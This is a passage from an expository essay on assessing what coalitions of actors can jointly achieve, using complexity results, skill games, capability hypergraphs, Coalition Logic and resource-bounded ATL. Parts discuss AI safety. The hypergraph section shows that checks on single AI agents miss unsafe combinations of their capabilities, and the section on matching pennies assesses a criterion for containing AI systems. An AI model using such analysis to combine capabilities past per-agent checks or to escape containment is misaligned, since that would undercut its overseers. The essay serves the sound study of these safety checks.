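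Chitnis and colleagues built on work by Shrot, Aumann and Kraus to ask whether such problems become easier when part of the game is small. In the table, a set of goals is *suitable* if it is feasible for the coalition and gives every member something it wants.

| Exact question | In general | With few goals | With few resource types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this coalition have a suitable set of goals? | NP-complete | tractable | hard |
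| Does any coalition of exactly $k$ members have one? | NP-complete | hard, even with one goal | hard |
| Does every suitable set for this coalition use resource $r$? | co-NP-complete | tractable | hard |
| Is every larger coalition that contains this one without a suitable set? | co-NP-complete | tractable | hard |

("Co-NP-complete" problems are as hard, but the quick confirmation is for a "no".)

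The problem is easier when there are few goals, because a computer can try every set of them. Ten goals give 1,024 sets, but forty give over a trillion. Limiting the number of resource types doesn't make the problem easy, because the members' wishes can be hard to reconcile even if money is the only resource. Suppose each goal costs one euro and each member has a list of goals it would accept. Finding a set of goals that the members can afford and that includes at least one from each list is a classic NP-complete problem.

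Chitnis and colleagues conclude that there is no point in limiting the size of the coalition either, which seems too strong. As they note, each member needs only one goal it wants, so for a given coalition it is enough to try sets with no more goals than members. With 100 goals, that is on the order of a million sets for three members but up to $10^{20}$ for ten, so only a tight limit helps.

They also report that most of these problems become tractable when the number of actors and the number of resource types are both small. This claim relies on a general textbook result about equations and inequalities in whole numbers. It probably doesn't hold when the amounts can be very large, because deciding whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total is already NP-complete, even though it involves only one equation.

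The definition behind the third question in the table gives a misleading result when a coalition has no suitable set of goals. It is then trivially true that every suitable set uses $r$, because there are none. Ana and Ben have no access, so by this definition a bicycle is "necessary" for them to get their summary. Wooldridge and Dunne therefore also define a resource as *strictly necessary* if it is necessary and the coalition is successful.

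### Finding the members

The difficulty in most of these results comes from satisfying everyone and has little to do with capability. But finding a coalition of $k$ members stays hard even if there is only one goal and everyone wants it. The question is then whether some $k$ actors have enough resources between them.

Shrot and colleagues had claimed that this search is tractable when the number of goals is small. Their method collected everyone whom a set of goals would satisfy and rejected the result unless it contained exactly $k$ people. Chitnis and colleagues point out that the method fails when goals require no resources and everyone wants all of them. Any group of $k$ people would then be a valid answer, but the method collects everyone, which is more than $k$ people, and returns "no".

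The proof that the search is hard starts from another hard problem, which amounts to finding $k$ guests at a party who are all strangers to each other. Each guest becomes an actor, and each pair of acquaintances becomes a resource type. Every guest has one unit of each resource, except those for pairs that include that guest. The goal needs $k-1$ units of every resource. A coalition of $k$ guests therefore has enough if, for each resource, at most one of them lacks it, which means that no two of them know each other. So a fast way to find capable coalitions would also be a fast way to find $k$ strangers.

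With only one resource type and one goal, the search would be easy, because we could pick the $k$ actors who have the most of that resource. With many types, an actor who has a lot of one may have little of another, and the best choice depends on who else is in the coalition.

An assessor can find a minimal coalition, though not necessarily the smallest one, by starting with everyone and going through the members one by one, dropping each person the rest can do without. One pass is enough, because anyone indispensable to a larger group is still indispensable after others have left. In the hospital example, she can't drop anyone. In the power plant example, the result depends on the order. If she drops the third plant first, the other two remain, but if she starts by dropping the first plant, she can also drop the second and only the third remains.

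This shortcut still requires a quick way to check each coalition, and Troquard's model doesn't always provide one. Even for a single actor with a single goal, checking means finding out whether a chain of steps leads from the resources to the goal. Troquard shows that this problem is NP-complete in an affine version without $\&$ and $\oplus$. Including them makes it PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. An assessor who doesn't need to represent one resource being turned into another, such as eggs into an omelette, is better off using the simple totals and a separate rule for reusable resources.

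## Combining the different abilities of several actors

Processor-hours can be added together because they are interchangeable. Ben's Tamil and Ana's statistics are different kinds of ability, and the two can produce a summary only if Ben reads the records and Ana then analyses what he has read. Carl and Dan, the teaching assistants who can each mark one of two exercises, are a simpler example of combining different abilities.

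### The graders' plan

Bílková and colleagues write out the marking step by step. Carl's half of the pile is $\alpha$ and Dan's half is $\beta$. $P_\alpha$ means that someone has marked all the proof theory in $\alpha$, and $M_\alpha$ means that someone has marked all the model theory in it. The subscripts $c$ and $d$ stand for Carl and Dan.

| | Carl | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| What he can do with each half | $\alpha \rhd_c P_\alpha,\ \ \beta \rhd_c P_\beta$ | $\alpha \rhd_d M_\alpha,\ \ \beta \rhd_d M_\beta$ |
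| What he has at the start | $\blacklozenge_c\alpha$ | $\blacklozenge_d\beta$ |
| When he gets the other half | $M_\beta \to \blacklozenge_c\beta$ | $P_\alpha \to \blacklozenge_d\alpha$ |

The proof also uses the assumption that each man does whatever he is able to do:

1. Carl has $\alpha$, so he marks the proof theory in it. This gives $P_\alpha$.
2. Dan has $\beta$, so he marks the model theory in it. This gives $M_\beta$.
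3. They swap. By the last row of the table, Dan now has $\alpha$ and Carl has $\beta$.
4. Carl marks the proof theory in $\beta$ and Dan the model theory in $\alpha$, which completes the job.

If we delete the last row, the proof stops after step 2 with half the marking done, although Carl and Dan have the same skills as before. They would get no further with a bad plan, such as one in which each man waits to receive the other's half before handing over his own, because they would never swap.

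The formulas do not record that Carl gives up $\alpha$ when Dan gets it, so according to them both men have both halves after step 3. This does no harm here because Carl has finished with $\alpha$ by then. But if both men needed the only answer key all day, we could use the same kind of proof to conclude that both had it, even though one of them would have to wait.

### Pooling skills

Most models of coalitions leave out the plan. Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Coalitional Skill Games*, give each agent $i$ a set of skills $S(i)$ and each task $t$ a set of required skills $S(t)$. A coalition $C$ has every skill that any member has, and it can perform the task if nothing is missing:

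$$S(t) \subseteq S(C), \qquad S(C)=\bigcup_{i\in C} S(i).$$

Carl and Dan pass this test even if they work in different cities and can never exchange piles, so passing it does not establish a joint capability. Failing it is more informative, because a coalition that lacks a required skill cannot succeed under any plan unless someone can learn the skill, or the coalition can hire someone who has it, in time.

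The test is quick, and we can also use it to find which agents have a *veto*, meaning that every coalition that can do the task includes them. To check whether an agent has one, we pool everyone else's skills and see whether a skill the task requires is missing. If we count archive access as a skill, Ana, Ben and Cy each have a veto over the summary. Ben would lose his if a second reader of Tamil joined.

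A *dummy* is an agent whose addition never changes whether a coalition succeeds. With a single task, an agent is not a dummy if it has some required skill $s$ such that the agents without $s$ together have every required skill the agent lacks. An agent with a required skill can still be a dummy. If Ben also knew statistics, Ana's statistics would add nothing to any coalition, because a coalition with Ben would already have them and a coalition without Ben could not read the records. For a single task, the agents that are not dummies are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal coalition. Deciding whether an agent is a dummy becomes co-NP-complete when the coalition must complete at least a certain number of tasks from a list.

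A set of skills has no room for degrees. Shehory and Kraus (1995), in *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents*, describe each agent by a vector of capabilities, a list of numbers with one entry for each kind of action. They add up the members' vectors and compare the total with what the task needs, entry by entry. Tran-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *An efficient vector-based representation for coalitional games*, also give agents a level in each skill, and each goal has a minimum level. An assessor who uses numbers like these has to choose a way of combining them for each skill separately:

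| Rule | Suitable for | Goes wrong for |
|---|---|---|
| union | a login that someone either has or lacks | a skill that people have to different degrees |
| sum | the force needed to lift a box | Tamil, since two beginners do not make a fluent reader |
| highest level | a translation that one person can do alone | the box, if nobody can lift it alone |

None of these rules covers the order in which tasks are done. A later paper by Shehory and Kraus, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, deals with tasks that must be done before others and with agents that belong to several coalitions at once.

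Skill games may look crude, but according to *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games*, they can represent any characteristic function, meaning any table that assigns a value to every possible coalition. One can always do this by giving each agent a private skill and inventing a task for each coalition that requires exactly its members' private skills. But someone must already know what each coalition can do to fill in the values, so this result doesn't help an assessor work that out.

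### Rules with several inputs

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) includes the intermediate steps. Its model is a *directed hypergraph*, which is a set of nodes and a list of rules. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs. A rule *fires* when all its inputs are present, and its outputs can then be inputs to other rules. Spera calls the nodes "capabilities", but they include tools and services as well as skills. In the terms defined earlier, a node can be an ability, a resource or a result.

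To find everything that a starting set $A$ can reach, we fire every rule whose inputs are present, add the outputs, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the *closure* of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. The hospital summary needs three rules:

1. archive access → the records
2. the records and Tamil → translated records
3. translated records, statistics and enough computing time → the summary

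Between them, Ben and Cy start with knowledge of Tamil and access to the archive. Rules 1 and 2 apply, so they can get as far as translating the records. Ana and Cy can only obtain the records, because neither can read Tamil.

The model gives the wrong answer for all three together unless an assessor first adds up their hours and puts the node "enough computing time" into the coalition's starting set. Spera forms that set by taking the union of the members' sets. None of the three has 8 processor-hours alone, so the node would otherwise be missing and rule 3 would never fire. The model would also wrongly allow two reports that each need 8 hours, because nothing in it is ever used up.

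The model also does not represent coordination separately. Spera assumes that whatever one member has is available to the others as soon as we consider them together. We could represent Carl and Dan's swap with a rule such as "Dan has finished $\beta$ → Carl has $\beta$", but we would already be assuming that the swap will work.

### Why checks on single agents do not carry over

Spera's main theorem needs only three nodes. One agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and the only rule is

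$$\{u_1,u_2\}\to\{f\},$$

where $f$ is something that neither agent should be able to reach. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

Call a starting set *safe* if its closure contains nothing forbidden. By the theorem, the union of several agents' sets can be unsafe even when each set is safe, so checking each agent separately does not establish that the combination is safe. This cannot happen if every rule has a single input, because anything the agents could reach together would then be at the end of a chain that starts from one item, and any agent who had that item could have followed the chain alone.

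An inspector who checks agents one at a time can guarantee that no combination of them reaches $f$, by making sure that no agent has $u_1$ and no rule produces it. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that an architecture that checks components one at a time can never guarantee the safety of the whole, "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". The theorem applies only to checks of whether each agent can reach $f$. The stricter check for $u_1$, however, also rules out every harmless use of it.

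The logical point is old, as Spera concedes. Computer scientists have known it for decades from the theory of *Horn clauses*, which are logical rules of the form "if all of these hold, then so does that", and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine individually harmless privileges. Spera claims to be the first to prove it formally for AI systems built from separate capabilities, which may be true but is a modest claim. He has a commercial interest in the method, since he has a provisional patent on it and works for a company, Minerva CQ. None of this affects the three-node proof, which anyone can check by hand, but two of the paper's larger claims fail the same kind of check.

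### Testing a coalition by minimal sets

A *minimal unsafe set* is a starting set that reaches something forbidden but would not if any one item were removed. In the three-node case, $\{u_1,u_2\}$ is one, and so is $\{f\}$, for an agent that has $f$ from the start. Spera proves that a coalition is unsafe exactly when its members' combined items contain a minimal unsafe set.

The same test works for a result that people want. One minimal set for the summary is archive access, knowledge of Tamil, statistics and enough computing time. Another is translated records, statistics and enough computing time. If someone leaked the translated records to Ana, she would need only more computing time.

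A minimal set contains items and a minimal coalition contains actors, so the two can differ in size. If Ben also had archive access, the minimal sets would stay the same, but he and Ana could produce the summary without Cy, since together they have 9 processor-hours.

Spera's first error is to state that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, and so presumably has no fast method. His own paper contains a fast method, in which we compute the closure of the set to see whether it is unsafe, then remove each item in turn and compute the closure again to see whether the set is still unsafe. A set of ten items takes eleven runs of the closure algorithm, and he shows that the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph.

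Listing *all* the minimal sets can take a long time because there can be so many. If a result needs 20 inputs and each has two interchangeable versions, there are $2^{20}$ minimal sets, over a million. Spera recommends computing the list once and then checking each new coalition against it. For a single coalition this seems unnecessary, since computing one closure gives the answer. The list is more useful for finding out which items to take away.

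*Capability Safety as Datalog*, a follow-up by Spera (2026), repeats the claim about difficulty and translates the hypergraphs into Datalog, a rule language for databases. The minimal unsafe sets become the minimal sets of facts that yield a forbidden conclusion. This is useful in practice because database researchers already have methods for updating an answer when someone adds or removes a rule, without recomputing it from scratch.

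### Whether gains diminish

The second claim that fails is that each additional item brings less than it would have brought earlier. Spera defines the gain from adding an item $v$ to a set $A$ as the growth in the number of reachable nodes:

$$\gamma(v,A)=|\mathrm{cl}(A\cup\{v\})|-|\mathrm{cl}(A)| .$$

He then states that this gain is *submodular*, which means that it can only stay the same or shrink as $A$ grows. His own three-node case contradicts this:

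| Starting set | Reachable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 |
| $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 1 |
| $u_2$ | $u_2$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$ | 3 |

Adding $u_2$ to nothing brings a gain of 1, and adding it to $u_1$ brings a gain of 2. If we didn't count $u_2$ itself, the gains would be 0 and 1, so the second would still be larger by 1.

Spera's longer example, an agent that books a trip to Paris, has twelve nodes and behaves in the same way. Understanding the customer's request lets the agent search for flights, hotels and visa rules, which makes four reachable nodes including the request itself. The customer's profile alone makes no other nodes reachable. With both, the agent can reach all twelve, so the profile adds one node by itself and eight after the request.

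Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a *greedy* method, which always adds the item with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total gain. Without the claim, the guarantee is unsupported. Suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock 100 results, that $w_1$ and $w_2$ each unlock one result alone, and that we may pick two items. The greedy method picks $w_1$ and $w_2$, because each adds 2 (itself and its result), while $u_1$ or $u_2$ alone adds only 1. Its total gain is 4, whereas picking $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have given 102.

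An assessor who looks for capable coalitions by adding whoever contributes most at each step can make the same mistake, because two actors who seem harmless or useless alone may be capable together.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also measured how often AI agents encounter rules with several inputs. He examined 900 traces from two public collections, each trace being a record of the tools that a task called for. He counted a trace if some result in it needed several inputs together and no chain of single-input steps could reach it.

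| Collection | Traces | With a joint dependency |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 39.4% to 45.8%, but it accounts only for the chance that the sampled traces were unusual. A larger risk is that the counting was wrong. TaskBench includes human-verified diagrams of which tools depend on which, but for ToolBench a program inferred the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the traces by hand, and on the ToolBench sample their agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That shows people can agree on what a joint dependency is, but not that the program's results match theirs, and Spera acknowledges that the program may systematically count too many or too few. He planned to repeat the study on two further collections with independent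 labels. The paper's table lists both as "pending", although the text says the study covers all four.

The 42.6% figure is based on tools rather than actors. Finding the best price for a trip, for example, counts as a joint dependency because it takes both a flight search and a hotel search, even if one agent runs both. The figure therefore suggests that steps with several inputs are common in this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how often the inputs belong to different agents or how often someone wanted to prevent the result.

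Spera also reports an experiment in which a simple workflow planner started a step before all its inputs had arrived in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. The tools in these traces returned results at different times. He says the experiment used 280 traces from ToolBench, but the 47.4% of 500 with joint dependencies comes to only 237. Either some of the 280 had no joint dependency or one of the numbers is wrong, so the 38.2% deserves little weight.

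### When each contribution can fail

In Spera's model, a rule always fires when its inputs are present. Spera announces a fast method for rules that fire only some of the time in his abstract, but his section on future research lists this as an open problem except in simple cases. The hospital example is a simple case because the summary requires every contribution and can be produced in only one way.

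Suppose that Ben reads all 200 records without a serious mistake in 90% of runs. If his mistakes fall on records at random, this means he misreads only about one record in 1,900. Suppose also that Ana's analysis is right in 95% of runs. If their failures are independent, the coalition succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 86\%$ of runs and meets the hospital's 80% standard.

That calculation keeps the archive open in every run, as the standard has done so far. Now suppose that the archive system is down one day in ten, and that the hospital wants its summary on whatever day it asks. It then has to count an outage as a failure, and the success rate becomes

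$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77 ,$$

which is below 80%. Ana, Ben and Cy are no worse at their jobs than before. The verdict changes because the assessor no longer holds the open archive fixed.

The combined success rate also depends on whether the failures are independent. Out of 100 runs, the reading fails in 10, the statistics in 5 and the archive in 10. If no two failures occurred in the same run, 25 runs would fail and the success rate would be 75%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, only 10 runs would fail and the rate would be 90%. The three failure rates alone therefore don't determine whether the combination passes.

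A second reader, as good as Ben and independent of him, makes a clear difference. Both readers fail in only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of runs, so at least one correct reading exists in 99%, and

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 0.85 .$$

This is enough if someone can recognise the correct reading. In 18% of runs, one reader is right and the other wrong. If nobody can tell which is right and Ana picks at random, she is wrong in half of these runs. The reading is then right in $81\% + 9\% = 90\%$ of runs, the same as with Ben alone, so the second reader doesn't help. To reach the 80% standard, Ana has to pick the correct version in about 70% of these disagreements. She doesn't read Tamil, but comparing the two versions would at least show her which passages to ask about.

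With a third reader of the same quality, she could go by the majority, and no one would have to judge the Tamil. At least two of the three are right in 97.2% of runs, which gives the whole summary an 83% chance of being right.

Extra readers help less if they fail for the same reasons. Suppose Ben fails in 10 of every 100 runs, and in 8 of those the cause is a smudged page that nobody could read. Other readers can then rescue at most 2 runs, so however many there are, the reading succeeds in at most 92% of runs and the summary in at most 79%, which is not enough.

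With outages counted, Ana, Ben and Cy are not a capable coalition at the 80% standard. They become one when the second reader joins and Ana can tell which reading is right. They would fall short again if any one of the four left, so the minimal coalition has four members, even though the second reader is superfluous by the skill test because Ben already reads Tamil.

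## Checking whether outsiders can prevent the result

The archive outages in the last calculation happened by chance, one day in ten. A person who can close the archive is a more serious obstacle, because she can do it on the day the hospital needs its summary. Suppose the hospital's head of records, Eva, can cancel Cy's login. We then need to know what Ana, Ben and Cy can achieve both if she cancels it and if she doesn't.

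A coalition has an *unopposed capability* for a result if its members can bring it about as long as no outsider interferes. It has a *guaranteed capability* if they can bring it about whatever outsiders do. So far, all the verdicts on Ana, Ben and Cy have concerned unopposed capability.

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman make a similar distinction for a computer whose processors share a memory. The designers want no processor to be permanently shut out of the memory. An older formula for this requirement is true if a processor could get access when all the others cooperated, which they call *collaborative possibility*. They prefer a formula that is true only if the processor can get access whatever the others do, which they call *adversarial possibility*.

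Adversarial possibility is the same as guaranteed capability. Collaborative possibility is weaker than unopposed capability, because outsiders who cooperate may help as well as stay out of the way. For example, Ana and Ben can't produce the summary without Cy if Eva merely leaves them alone, but they could if she gave Ana a login.

### A single round of choices

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed *Coalition Logic* to reason about guarantees. In its basic model, every actor chooses a strategy at the same time, and the choices together determine the outcome. A *strategy* is a rule that tells an actor what to do in each situation it may meet, and a *strategy profile* has one strategy for each member of a coalition. Let $\sigma_C$ be a profile for coalition $C$, let $\sigma_{\bar C}$ be the choices of everyone else, and let $o$ give the outcome. Then $C$ can guarantee a result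 $\varphi$, written $[C]\varphi$, if

$$\exists \sigma_C\ \forall \sigma_{\bar C}:\quad o(\sigma_C,\sigma_{\bar C}) \text{ satisfies } \varphi .$$

In words, the members have a strategy profile such that every response by outsiders still leads to $\varphi$.

Suppose for now that Eva can cancel the login only at noon, and that Ana and Ben make no mistakes. The three start work at eight in the morning, and Cy can either fetch records whenever Ben is ready for more or copy all 200 before noon.

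| | Eva leaves the login open | Eva cancels it at noon |
|---|---|---|
| **Cy fetches records as Ben needs them** | summary | no summary |
| **Cy copies all the records first** | summary | summary |

A coalition can guarantee a result if every cell in at least one row contains it. The first row fails this test because its right-hand cell lacks the summary, but the second row passes. Ana, Ben and Cy can therefore guarantee the summary, but only if Cy copies the records first. The test doesn't show whether a coalition's members would settle on the right row. Hawke points out in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that Coalition Logic avoids this question by apparently assuming perfectly reliable communication.

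In some games neither side can guarantee anything. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, and player 1 wins if both show the same face:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | match | mismatch |
| **Tails** | mismatch | match |

Player 1 chooses the row, and each row contains a match and a mismatch, so he can guarantee neither. Player 2 chooses the column and can guarantee neither for the same reason. Together they can choose any cell, so they can guarantee either result.

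*Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) calls the position of each single player *full inability* and proposes it as a criterion for containing AI systems. A contained system should be unable to guarantee a breach and also unable to guarantee that none occurs, since it could use the second power as leverage. But a perfect container fails this criterion. If a breach is impossible, none will occur whatever the system does, so by the definition above the system can guarantee that none occurs.

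### Who sees whose choice

Swapping "there is" and "for all" in the definition gives the weaker claim that for every choice the outsiders might make, the coalition has *some* reply that leads to the result. Pauly calls the stronger notion $\alpha$-effectivity and the weaker one $\beta$-effectivity. In matching pennies, each player has the weaker power over a match, because whichever face the other coin shows, he could put down the same one, but this is useful only if he sees the other coin first.

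Alur and colleagues describe two systems in which a program sets a variable $x$ and its environment sets a variable $y$. They differ only in that the environment chooses $y$ without knowing the new value of $x$ in the first system, but can make $y$ depend on that value in the second. The same sequences of values can occur in both, but only in the second can the environment ensure that $x$ and $y$ are always equal. A complete list of the possible sequences is therefore not enough to work out what anyone can guarantee.

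Chance needs separate treatment. Pauly suggests treating a draw from a face-down pack as a game against Nature, who chooses the card. This gives the right answer for Kenny's cards, because Nature can always deal black to someone who wants red. For the hospital it is too pessimistic. Ben makes a serious mistake in 10% of runs, and if Nature chose when, she would choose every time. It is better to keep the probabilities and apply the worst case only to people:

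$$\exists \sigma_C\ \forall \sigma_{\bar C}:\quad P(\varphi \mid \sigma_C,\sigma_{\bar C}) \ge 0.8 .$$

By this standard, a player of matching pennies still can't guarantee a match. But if he tosses his coin without letting the other player see how it lands, he will get a match half the time whatever she does, so he would meet a standard that required only a 50% chance.

### Combining two guarantees

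Suppose one coalition can guarantee $\varphi$, another can guarantee $\psi$, and they have no members in common. Together they can then guarantee both:

$$[C]\varphi \wedge [D]\psi \;\to\; [C\cup D](\varphi\wedge\psi) \qquad \text{if } C\cap D=\emptyset .$$

This principle, called *superadditivity*, has a short proof. $C$ has a profile that leads to $\varphi$ whatever everyone else does, including $D$. Likewise, $D$ has a profile that leads to $\psi$ whatever everyone else does, including $C$. If both coalitions follow these profiles, both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ occur.

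The two coalitions have to be separate because one person can't follow two strategies at once. The baker with one bag of flour, for example, can guarantee the loaves or the rolls, but not both.

It follows that two coalitions with no members in common can never guarantee opposite results, because together they would guarantee a contradiction. If an assessor reads in one report that Ana, Ben and Cy can guarantee the summary, and in another that Eva can guarantee there won't be one, the assessor knows that at least one of the reports is wrong. It also follows that a coalition never loses a guarantee by gaining a member, because the old members can carry on as before.

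Pauly offers a possible exception from robot football. A team might lose its ability to win when a broken robot joins it and keeps blocking the opponents' goal. But the robot would block the goal just as well if we counted it as an outsider, so the team loses that ability because the robot is on the pitch, not because it is a member.

Superadditivity gives only a minimum, and a coalition may be able to guarantee more than its members' separate guarantees add up to. Pauly compares two small games:

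| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top row** | $s$ | $s$ |
| **Game 1, bottom row** | $s$ | $t$ |
| **Game 2, top row** | $s$ | $s$ |
| **Game 2, bottom row** | $s$ | $s$ |

Testing each player alone would not distinguish the two games. In both, each player alone can guarantee $s$ and neither alone can guarantee $t$. But the pair can bring about $t$ by acting together in game 1, and they can't in game 2.

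Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that the usual models of such games assume too much. One assumption is *independence*, which means that any joint action available to one coalition can be combined with any joint action available to another, separate coalition. Herzig and colleagues give a counterexample in which two people stand at a door too narrow for both to walk through at once. Each can walk through if the other stands still. Independence holds again if we list what people can *try* to do, since both can try to walk through at once. But then neither can guarantee getting in, because the other might try at the same moment.

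Rights don't combine either. In an example of Pauly's, Alice and Bob enter a room with one empty chair, and each has the right to sit on it, but they can't both exercise that right. Superadditivity therefore gives wrong answers if "can" is read as "may".

The most likely mistake in practice is to combine two *unopposed* capabilities. Suppose one team can produce the summary and another the report on waiting times, and each needs all 8 processor-hours in a shared account. If we test each team while the other is away, both pass. But neither team can guarantee its document, because the other could use up the hours first. Superadditivity therefore doesn't apply, and the teams can't produce both documents.

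Pauly also tried to prove that superadditivity and a few simpler conditions describe exactly the patterns of power that such games can produce. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found a mistake in the proof, and the theorem fails for some games with infinitely many outcomes. The argument for superadditivity doesn't depend on that theorem.

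### Several rounds

Eva might act at any time during the 24 hours, so describing the situation takes more than one round of choices. Alur and colleagues designed *alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, for such cases. In each round every player makes a move, and the moves together determine the next position. A strategy now specifies a player's move after every possible history of the game. The formula $\langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle\Diamond\varphi$ means that coalition $A$ has a strategy profile that eventually ($\Diamond$) leads to $\varphi$, whatever the other players do. Other formulas express that $A$ can keep $\varphi$ true forever, or can make it true in the next round. The formulas about the next round correspond to Coalition Logic (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard 2009, *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*).

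Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a train at a railway crossing:

| Position | Who moves | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | train | stay outside, or request entry |
| Requested | controller | grant, deny or delay the request |
| Granted | train | enter, or give up the permission |
| Inside | controller | keep the gate closed, or reopen it to new requests |

We work backwards from the goal to find the positions from which the train can guarantee that it gets inside. It can guarantee this from "granted", because the next move is its own, but not from "requested", because the controller may deny or delay the request forever. It therefore can't guarantee it from "outside" either. The controller alone can't guarantee that the train gets inside, since the train may never request entry. Together, the train and the controller can guarantee it from any position.

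Once the train has permission, it can guarantee entry because the controller has no move that takes the permission back. If we added such a move, the train could no longer guarantee entry from "granted".

A computer can do this backward search in time proportional to the size of the game, but the number of positions typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. The method assumes that every player sees the whole position. If players have only partial information, the problem is in general *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

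### Guarantees within a budget

ATL has no costs, so a strategy may use any amount of money or computing time. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Technical Report: Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, add a budget $b$, which lists an amount of each resource. A coalition $A$ can ensure a goal within budget $b$ if it has a strategy profile that leads to the goal whatever outsiders do, and if along every path that might result,

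$$\sum_{j=0}^{i}\mathrm{cost}_A(j)\;\le\; b \qquad\text{for every round } i .$$

Here $\mathrm{cost}_A(j)$ is the total amount of resources the members use in round $j$, and anything they produce counts as a negative cost. Because the inequality must hold after every round, the coalition can't use more than it has now and produce the difference later.

In an example from Alechina and colleagues, there are two agents and two resources, which we can call coins and tickets:

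| Position | Agent | Action | Effect on resources | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | sell | uses 1 ticket, produces 2 coins | Middle |
| Middle | 2 | buy | uses 1 coin, produces 1 ticket | Start |
| Middle | 1 | finish | uses 5 coins | Goal |

Agent 1 can reach the goal alone with a budget of 3 coins and 1 ticket. It sells the ticket, which brings it to 5 coins, and finishes. No smaller budget is enough, because only agent 2 can return them to the start for another sale.

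Together, the agents need only 1 ticket and no coins. A sale followed by a purchase takes them back to the start with one more coin and the same ticket. After three rounds they have 3 coins and 1 ticket, and agent 1 can sell and finish as before. As in the breakfast example, adding up what they hold at the start would give the wrong answer.

The example also shows why production makes such questions harder for a computer. If actions only use up resources, the budget can only shrink, so a game with 10 positions and a budget of 8 units has at most 90 combinations of position and remaining budget, and a program can check them all. If actions also produce resources, holdings can grow without limit, and there can be infinitely many combinations to check.

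Alechina and colleagues get around this by looking for loops that return the coalition to the same position with more of one resource and no less of any other. The coalition can repeat such a loop as often as it likes, so their program treats the coalition's supply of that resource as infinite. The program always reaches an answer, but the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the question.

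Not every logic with production allows such a method. Bulling and Farwer had earlier proved that a number of resource logics based on ATL are undecidable. Alechina and colleagues trace the main difference to idling. In their own logic, every agent can always do nothing without using resources, so a plan that reaches the goal within budget can then continue forever. One of Bulling and Farwer's versions has no such idle action, and the problem is undecidable if every course of events has to continue forever but decidable if it may stop.

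Bulling and Nguyen (2015), in *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources*, and *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) add further cases:

| What actions can do to resources | Can a program always find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Only use them up | yes |
| Produce a limited total amount | yes |
| Produce any amount, with free idling (Alechina and colleagues) | yes, but it may need enormous memory |
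| Produce any amount, in several of Bulling and Farwer's logics | no |
| Produce any amount of one resource that all agents share | yes |
| Produce any amount of two or more shared resources | no |
| Produce any amount, while one resource always runs down | yes |

An assessor with a deadline will rarely encounter the undecidable cases, because the time left is a resource that always decreases. The hospital, for example, has 24 hours, and its processor-hours can only decrease.

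In Alechina and colleagues' logic, a budget limits only the coalition, and outsiders can use unlimited resources. The logic can therefore underestimate the coalition. If an outsider could stop it only by buying up all the computing time, but has no money to do so, the logic still treats the coalition as unable to guarantee the result. Some versions of Bulling and Farwer's logic limit both sides.

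### When Eva can cancel the login

Suppose Cy can copy 50 records an hour, so copying all 200 takes four hours. Eva can cancel his login at any moment, which stops the summary unless he already has all the records. Eva can therefore guarantee that the three don't produce the summary, and they can't guarantee that they do, although their unopposed capability is as good as before.

A notice period would change this. If the system keeps a login open for four hours after Eva cancels it, Cy can start copying at once and finish in time. The system itself has to enforce the delay. If the hospital only has a rule that Eva should give four hours' notice, she can break it, so Cy is not guaranteed to finish.

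If the coalition starts the 24 hours with a full copy on a drive Eva can't reach, she can no longer prevent the summary by cancelling the login. Ana, Ben and Cy then succeed in about 86% of runs whatever she does, which meets the 80% standard. The copy also protects them from the archive outages that had lowered their success rate to 77%, so they no longer need a second reader. The copy must be up to date because the summary has to agree with the records. If the drive is Ana's, she and Ben can manage without Cy.

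They could also bring Eva into the coalition. Her choices then become part of the coalition's strategy profile, and the profile in which she leaves the login open leads to the summary. If she can only cancel logins, the minimal coalition that can guarantee the summary is all four people. If she can also issue logins, she can give one to Ana, so Ana, Ben and Eva are enough. This does not mean that Eva is willing to help.

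Eva may not be the only person who can interfere, since a resource is by definition something that someone else can withdraw. Suppose a computer administrator can close any one of the three computing accounts before the work starts. The coalition can do without Cy's hours but not Ana's or Ben's, so it cannot guarantee the result even with Eva on its side. "Whatever outsiders do" therefore covers only the outsiders and actions that the assessor has listed, and a claim of guaranteed capability should include that list.

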